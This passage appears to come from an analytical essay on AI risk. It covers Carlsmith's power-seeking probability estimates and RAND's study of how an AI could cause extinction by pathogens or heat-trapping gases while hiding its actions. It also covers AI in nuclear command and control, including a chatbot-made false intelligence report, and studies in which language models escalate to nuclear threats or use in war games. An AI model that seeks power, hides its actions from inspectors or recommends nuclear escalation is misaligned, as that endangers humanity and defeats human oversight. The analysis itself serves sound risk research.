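The test results that Mills reported in November 2026 were warnings without a disaster, and both companies said at the time that they might delay releases. Such delays are the sort of correction Carlsmith hoped for, but they will be harder to keep up if the alignment tax is high. Researchers use this term for the money or ability given up to make a system safe, and a developer who accepts this loss may fall behind one who does not.

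### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming that all the earlier ones are true. His later *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the median estimates that the forecasting company Good Judgment had collected from superforecasters by May 2023. The table also includes Soares's off-the-cuff figures.

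| By 2070, if the rows above are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
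| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith's total comes from this multiplication:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

He chose 40% for the third premise partly because developers may find it fairly easy to train away the power-seeking they can see, and because tests should reveal many problems before release. He was more pessimistic about the fourth because he expected careless developers to release risky systems and put pressure on other developers. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of control over all of humanity.

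Small changes to these numbers have a large combined effect. If every probability rises by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, the product is 12.7%. If every one falls by ten points, it is 1.6%, about an eighth as much. Few people could confidently say whether the probability of any of the premises is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

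Other reviewers of his argument disagreed far more. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the overall risk by 2070 at 0.5% and Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%. Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, mostly because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Kokotajlo's figure is about three million times Thorstad's. Breaking the argument into premises shows where the reviewers disagree, though their overall estimates remain far apart.

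Part of the disagreement is about values. Superforecasters gave only 40% to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics. Someone who thinks a world run by AI might turn out well can therefore reach a lower overall probability than Carlsmith while expecting the same events.

### Whether multiplying the steps misleads

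Soares argued that Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps lowers the final estimate, because people who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a middling probability. Six steps at 50% each give about 1.6%, while three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent with it.

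There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. The chance that two things both happen is always the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The danger is that forecasters forget the last part, because it is hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pessimists are broadly right about AI. If they are, each of six steps has a 90% chance, and if they are wrong, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and careless multiplication gives 1.6%. The correct answer is much higher:

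0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

A forecaster who took account of the earlier steps would estimate 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each of the last three steps, and multiplying those figures also gives 27%.

The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them about the whole argument, the median was 1%. The gap looks like an example of this mistake, but medians can produce one even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people judge two steps. One gives 100% and 10%, another 10% and 100%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the median of the three people's totals is 10%. Kokotajlo's answers avoid this problem because they come from one person. His six probabilities multiply to about 44%, well below his overall 65%, although he may have included disasters that don't fit the six premises.

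Carlsmith acknowledged that power-seeking AI could cause catastrophe in ways his estimate omits, so the probability he calculated is a lower bound even for that kind of catastrophe. A laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He thought these cases would add only a percentage point or two. He also left out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists gradual disempowerment among the concerns other researchers have raised. In this scenario, people slowly lose control of the economy, politics and culture as they come to rely on AI, without any system having to seize control.

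Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on many conditions all being met. He imagined a forecaster who believes humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If the forecaster gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that this works only if all three are necessary, and people might survive without one of them. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a related model in which humanity is destroyed only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no idea whether any of them will hold should expect a higher risk than they would get by multiplying the layers' individual chances of failure.

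Listing ways to fail has its own bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance, the total risk is about 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total is below 10%. Participants in a discussion reported in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* thought Carlsmith's structure favoured optimism, but warned against simply replacing it with one that favours pessimism.

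Vivid stories can also make a chain of events seem too likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument, which he called "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discusses it with are already concerned about AI. Writing out the steps is a good defence against overestimating the likelihood of the whole chain, so the format that Soares distrusts has some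 value.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead because a few very high estimates dominate them. He tried to account for how uncertain each probability is and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%, with the risk more likely than not below 3%. Averages can mislead about what the risk most probably is, but they are the right figure for betting on whether a catastrophe will happen. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably 1%, but someone placing a bet should use the average, 5.9%.

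### The case for near certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky had already called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem.

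Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves better, and nobody knows what goals it ends up with. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because it contains energy, after which humans invented sweeteners with almost none. They argue that very few of the goals a superintelligence might have would be best served by keeping people alive and free. They also think it would win any conflict with humanity, even if nobody can predict how, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will use. Finally, they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough.

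In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book never fully explains some of its premises and that some of its examples don't quite make sense. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and criticise its lack of evidence. They have a stake in the matter because their company works on automating jobs.

In the discussion under Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, and estimates it at 1 to 10%. He says Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that present safety work will be insufficient even if developers slow down and get help from AI systems of roughly human ability. One of his main arguments is that developers can test models in many situations. A commenter objects that they cannot test the situation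 that matters, in which the system really could take over.

That objection is a good reason to distrust reassuring test results, but it does not justify near certainty, because a method that nobody can test in advance might still work. Yudkowsky and Soares need strong evidence that the method would fail. An analogy with evolution does not provide it, because evolution had no intentions and never checked its results.

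The book's claim is about what happens once someone builds superintelligence, so comparing it directly with Carlsmith's 5% is misleading. If his first two premises are true, the probabilities he gives the other four multiply to about 10%. To reach 95%, those probabilities would have to average almost 99%. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that the exact number matters less than it seems, because he and critics such as MacAskill may agree on many policies whether the risk is 20% or far higher.

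### Whether AI could physically kill everyone

Even a complete loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses extinction separately. The most detailed study of the question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the research organisation RAND. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but did not estimate whether it would try.

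They judged pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached, and an AI could help spread it quickly worldwide. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

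Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for people to live. Ordinary global warming would not do this, because people could move towards the poles. To cause such a catastrophe, the AI would have to get factories to make the gases without inspectors noticing.

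Vermeer believes none of this could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim to cause human extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating after human society collapsed. He thinks it plausible that someone could build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that these obstacles matter much less once people have lost control. An AI that ruled the world could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which the AI must cause extinction before people can react. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, so it gives no reason to think the earlier steps are more likely. It also doesn't explain why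 an AI in complete control would want everyone dead.

In Soares's own scenario, microscopic machines spread unnoticed into every person's blood and then kill everyone at once, so the AI doesn't need to rule for long first. He thinks only the intelligence to build them is missing, since living cells already build complicated molecular machines and an AI could hire people over the internet to do laboratory work. RAND's study of known threats can't rule this out. But Carlsmith found scenarios of sudden takeover harder to construct if he excluded such technology, engineered diseases and an unlimited ability to hack computers.

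Of the three threats, nuclear weapons were the only one that RAND thought AI could not use to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too widely dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the most combustible places would still produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Other modellers expect less smoke and a milder effect on the climate. Five billion deaths would be about six times the threshold for a global catastrophe, but about three billion people would survive. An AI that still relied on human workers for electricity and computer chips might not survive such a war.

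## How AI could contribute to nuclear war

Most of the ways AI could help start a nuclear war don't require it to have goals of its own. A program under human control can report an attack that isn't happening, or help a country accurately locate the missiles that its rival depends on for safety. Someone can therefore expect AI to make nuclear war more likely even if they reject the argument that humans could lose control of it.

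The danger centres on nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for AI there: warning of an attack, finding targets, and helping leaders decide. The nine nuclear-armed states organise command and control differently and keep most of it secret, so outsiders know more about the possible uses of AI than about which systems are installed.

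### False warnings

Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radar then follows the missile. Software has to separate these signals from harmless ones, such as sunlight reflected off clouds. A false alarm from this software could lead to war if the officers on duty believe it and a leader orders retaliation before the supposed warheads land.

Automated warning systems can raise false alarms without AI. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and states have used this kind of automation for decades. Su and colleagues found that many nuclear-armed states had explored adding AI to early warning, but found no direct link yet between AI and the warning systems states are building to let them launch before an attack lands. A nuclear launch caused by an AI system's false alarm is therefore conjecture.

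Real attacks are so rare that most alarms from a warning system would probably be false even if AI made false alarms much less common. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and that the system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm once every ten years. In 1,000 years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to only about 9%.

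The improvement could even raise the risk through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The risk depends on how often people act on a false alarm:

false alarms per year × chance that people believe one

If officers believe 1% of the old system's false alarms, they act on one about every 1,000 years. Suppose the new system raises a false alarm only once a century, but officers believe 15% of them because they have hardly ever seen it fail. They would then act on one about every 670 years. These percentages are also invented, and no public data give the real ones. But the calculation shows why testing the software alone can't establish that AI makes a warning system safer.

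Developers also have very little data to train such a system on, because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attacks. A hostile state could tamper with the data they do have. Some governments worry that the system would miss a stealthy or very precise strike. They might set it to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which would produce more false alarms.

### Less time to decide

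A leader traditionally has roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and weigh a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The essay warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to under ten minutes. People in a hurry tend to settle on the first idea someone proposes. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and the president's advisers had time to discard them.

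Russia, China and the United States have all developed glide weapons, so more of the hardware behind this danger already exists than for most of the others. How much AI adds to this danger is harder to establish. Glide weapons aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. Much of the lost warning time comes from their low flight path, which hides them from ground radar with or without AI. Satellites can still detect the launch.

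India and Pakistan have even less time because they are neighbours. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani targets, including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their speed and the short distance are enough to explain the lack of warning. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its reactions with AI. That is a reasonable inference, but Pakistan is not known to have such a plan.

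AI could also give leaders more time, and this is one of the best arguments for using it. The time available for a decision is roughly:

warning time − time to assess the warning − time to transmit orders

In an invented example, the warning time is 25 minutes, assessment takes 6 and other steps take 4, so a leader has 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the leader has 20. If a rival then builds a weapon that cuts the warning time to 12 minutes, the leader has 7, compared with 2 without the AI.

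The extra minutes help only if leaders use them to check the warning. Some countries are prepared to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before the attacker's warheads land. Su and colleagues report that the United States keeps this option open, that outside analysts think Russia does too, and that American officials suspect China of moving towards it. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has said that China can react "within a few minutes". Commanders who plan to react that quickly might use faster software to launch sooner.

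### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country believing that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. To protect them, countries hide some on submarines and move others around on land. If a rival's AI could find these weapons by combining satellite images, sonar and other data, a government might decide in a crisis to use them before it lost them. A government might do the same if it wrongly believed that a rival's AI could find them.

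Companies can already track many ships on the surface. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jing'an, a Chinese firm, boasted of locating more than 100 American warships within days by cross-checking huge amounts of ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications. The boast is only weak evidence of a threat to submarines, because satellite images can also show surface ships but not submarines deep underwater.

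Mobile missiles are easier to find than they used to be. According to AI Frontiers, American drones in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran circled overhead and tried to destroy hidden missiles before Iranian crews could fire them. The hunt went on for months, which suggests that it never came close to finding all the missiles.

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find almost everything at once. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is:

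0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

On average, two or three launchers would survive, and each might carry enough warheads to destroy a city. But the launchers' chances of survival may not be independent, because one breakthrough in sensors could expose the whole force. There are also far fewer submarines than mobile launchers. Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy might need to find just that one.

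Nobody has shown in public that AI can reliably track submarines, but specialists take the possibility seriously. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The report argued for putting missiles on road vehicles in case AI and better sensors made submarines vulnerable. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing worry instead that American AI will learn to find missiles on road vehicles.

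A government that fears it can't hide its nuclear weapons may respond in ways that are more dangerous than the technology that could find them. It may build more weapons or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, which would make any false alarm much more dangerous.

AI Frontiers describes a broader version of the same insecurity. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, but political leaders seem to believe that second place in AI would leave them helpless. In the extreme case, a government might attack before its rival's lead became permanent. This scenario is speculative, but the race is real. American, Russian and Chinese leaders have all described leadership in AI as decisive or essential.

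### False intelligence and the Chinese ship

Leaders also rely on reports of what a rival is doing, and AI can make these reports false, by design or by mistake. AI Frontiers reports that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have taken AI-generated images as real, reacted to them and spread them online. It also reports that Chinese forces have practised for battles in which each side uses AI to distort what the other believes is happening. There is no public evidence that an AI-generated fake has brought any state close to using nuclear weapons.

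The most serious known mistake happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when a false intelligence report produced using AI warned the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the mistake that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

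The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which military officials are used to trusting.

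The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the error and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The evidence for this account is good enough to take seriously, but it comes from anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four of them for the planned interception and only two for the preparations for boarding. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's request for comment. The public does not know what the ship was carrying or where it was going (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Some retellings exaggerated the story. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started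 a war* described the ship as carrying "nuclear arms", although the false report had described only components.

The incident is a useful example because it went through the first steps of a chain that could end in nuclear war.

| Step | What happened in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| False report | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, and an analyst sent out the result |
| Missed check | The report circulated through the military as ordinary intelligence |
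| Military action | Aircraft took off, but officials stopped the operation before anyone boarded |
| Escalation between the United States and China | None |
| Nuclear use | None |

It shows that the first two steps can happen in a modern military and that the third can begin. It says very little about the others. Suppose one forecaster thinks that boarding the ship would have had a 5% chance of leading to combat between American and Chinese forces, and that such combat would have had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use. The chance of nuclear use after a boarding is then:

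0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

Another forecaster who chooses 20% and 10% gets 2%, 40 times as much. No event in spring 2026 shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

Older cases better show what might have followed, and they are mildly reassuring. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors eventually searched the ship and found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, after intelligence staff misidentified the building. Neither mistake led to fighting between the two countries, though two cases can't rule out a risk of several per cent that such a mistake would.

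Both errors happened without chatbots, so false intelligence is not a new danger. AI adds to the risk if it makes such errors more common or harder to catch, and there are reasons to suspect that it does. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster and that younger ones may trust it too readily. The American military had no single set of rules for checking information from AI. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. One source said the ship was not an isolated case, but nobody has published error rates for reports written with AI or without it.

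People were involved at every step. One analyst trusted the chatbot, and others trusted the report before officials caught the mistake. A rule that a human must make the final decision would not have prevented the false report, but it might have prevented a war, since in this case people did check before they acted.

### Whether leaders would let a machine launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying terms, to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

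Some of these pledges are firmer than others. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made theirs in a joint paper in 2022. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden stressed human control at a meeting in November 2024, and an American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop. In India, Su and colleagues found only an unofficial discussion as late as October 2025. The states have also not settled which actions a human must control. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and no other information might satisfy the wording of a pledge without exercising much judgement.

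There is no public evidence that any state lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The closest known system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership stopped responding, authority to launch could pass to a small crew in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

AI Frontiers argues that governments won't let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish anyone who proposed it. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China one man holds the authority to launch. Militaries also have little practical need for AI to make this decision. AI helps them find thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but most nuclear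 targets are large and chosen in advance.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. AI Frontiers, apparently referring to this study, says that none of more than 9,000 requests involved AI for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about the military's ordinary priorities, but a government would probably not publish a request for a secret launch system.

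The case against delegation is strong in peacetime but weaker for a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they give an order. American presidents from Dwight Eisenhower onwards gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency when they feared losing the ability to retaliate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automation reduces human control. A government might therefore see some advantage in a machine that could only retaliate. This is still conjecture, and delegation looks less likely than the other ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. AI Frontiers makes a similar judgement, dismissing delegated launch but expecting AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war themselves.

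In *Beyond human-in-the-loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, much as regulators limit the risk of serious accidents at nuclear power plants. The limit would apply to the combined risk from people and machines, so a state couldn't meet it just by keeping a person involved in launch decisions.

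It would be hard to prove that a state meets a limit on accidental launches. Suppose the limit were one in a million years. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million years of operation without an accidental launch. The nine nuclear-armed states together have roughly 500 years of experience. Engineers would instead have to estimate how often each part fails and combine the results, as they do for power plants. Other countries would then have to trust calculations about systems they aren't allowed to inspect.

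### The games behind the "95%"

Researchers can't observe how AI advice affects a real nuclear crisis, so they test language models in simulated ones. In a 2024 war game, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game offered no nuclear options.

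Kenneth Payne's study at King's College London attracted far more attention. AI Frontiers repeated the popular version of its result, that language models had "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That wording is misleading because the 95% is not a share of decisions.

Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The leaders had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option's severity but showed the models only descriptions.

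Payne reports that in 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. He gives the same figure for games in which at least one side reached a score of 450, the level of a single small nuclear strike on a military target. He calls this second result "tactical nuclear use", but two of the options scored above 450 only threaten a strike on cities. He records three occasions on which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with actual use may be lower than 95%.

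The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, with a game against itself counted as two.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Score of 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The share of games in which a player crosses a line can be much higher than the share of decisions that cross it, because a long game gives the players many chances. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of crossing the line, about 95% of games would include at least one crossing. The 9% is illustrative and not an estimate of the models' behaviour, since choices in a real game influence one another.

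Full nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. Gemini did so in a scenario where intelligence reports indicated that the enemy was about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option, once a campaign of several smaller nuclear strikes and once a final warning, and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum. Payne gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of such an accident, depending on how risky the model rated the situation. At 10%, a player who takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. No real nuclear force could operate for long with that accident rate, so these two wars reflect the simulation's rules more than the model's choices.

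The rules also rewarded escalation. A side generally gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". The models may therefore have escalated because it helped them win. But the scoring doesn't fully explain their behavior, since none of them chose even a symbolic concession in roughly 650 choices, though the option was available.

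Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the change. Still, a model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently in another, which matters to anyone buying such a system for military use.

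*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Payne's abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay runs his own simulations of specific wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030, and gives the model military doctrine and historical cases. When a side uses nuclear weapons in these simulations, it is usually about to lose a regional war, and the use tends to stay limited. The most common endings are stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay found similar patterns in exercises with people, which gives the results some support, but the material he supplies may steer the model towards familiar conclusions. He says he aims to explore possibilities, not to predict.

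### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions, with no game to win. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

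In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

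The result from Jensen and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict Payne's 95%, because the two studies counted different things. Payne counted games in which either side crossed a threshold at any point, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers to separate questions. The models in the Jensen study also had no score to improve and faced no opponent that had just attacked them.

The models often answered the same escalation prompt differently across runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of these prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model can show this little agreement and still usually give the same answer. If it gave its most common answer 84% of the time, all five runs would give that answer on about 42% of prompts. But an official who asked only once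 could not tell whether the answer was the model's usual one. Consistency also did not imply caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model, chose nuclear use most often.

The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on added threats. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. The difference between countries may partly reflect their real policies. For example, models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

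Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so nobody can say whether 8% or 23% is high. Experienced officials might threaten nuclear force just as often in these scenarios. The multiple-choice format also left out many things governments do in a crisis, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time.

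### What simulations can add to a forecast

Both studies are good evidence about what particular models do with particular instructions. They show that escalation is a possible failure, that it depends heavily on the wording and the situation, and that one test is not enough to call a model safe. They do not measure the probability of nuclear war. For that, a forecaster needs something like this:

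crises per year × share in which leaders rely on AI advice × increase in the chance of nuclear use because of that advice

Suppose there is a serious crisis between nuclear powers every five years, leaders rely on AI advice in a tenth of them, and the advice raises the chance of nuclear use by one percentage point. The added risk is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02% per year

That is one chance in 5,000. All three inputs are invented. The simulations provide evidence only about the last, and that evidence is indirect because a leader can ignore a machine's advice. If the advice is more cautious than what the leader's own staff would have given, it lowers the risk instead of raising it. The formula also leaves out false warnings, the detection of hidden missiles, and false intelligence.

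An experiment with people could narrow the range of estimates for the last input. Researchers could give the same crisis to many teams of experienced officials, let half of them consult a language model, and compare how often each half chose to use nuclear weapons. Any difference between the rates would show the effect of the advice in that exercise. The comparison would work only if nuclear use were fairly common in the exercise. With 50 teams in each half, an increase from 1% to 2% would be almost impossible to detect.

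## Estimating the risk from the historical record

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many forecasters start from this record because simulated crises can't show how often real ones end in nuclear war. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. For nuclear war, it is zero in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026. But zero is a poor forecast because it would mean that nuclear war can't happen.

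### Turning zero into a probability

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, dealt with this problem in the 18th century with his rule of succession. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, the probability that it happens next year is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For nuclear war, the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2%. It assumes that the chance of war is unknown but the same every year, and that before seeing any data, the forecaster finds every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without.

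The Jeffreys prior, named after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, gives more initial weight to chances near 0 or 100%. The formula becomes:

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Jeffreys's formula gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, which is roughly half of Laplace's estimate. The record contains no nuclear wars, so the numerator is only what each formula adds, which is one war for Laplace and half a war for Jeffreys. If there had been ten nuclear wars in those 81 years, the choice of formula would matter little, because the estimates would be 13.3% and 12.8%.

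The record also doesn't rule out an annual risk of a few percent. Even if the risk were 3.6% a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be one in twenty.

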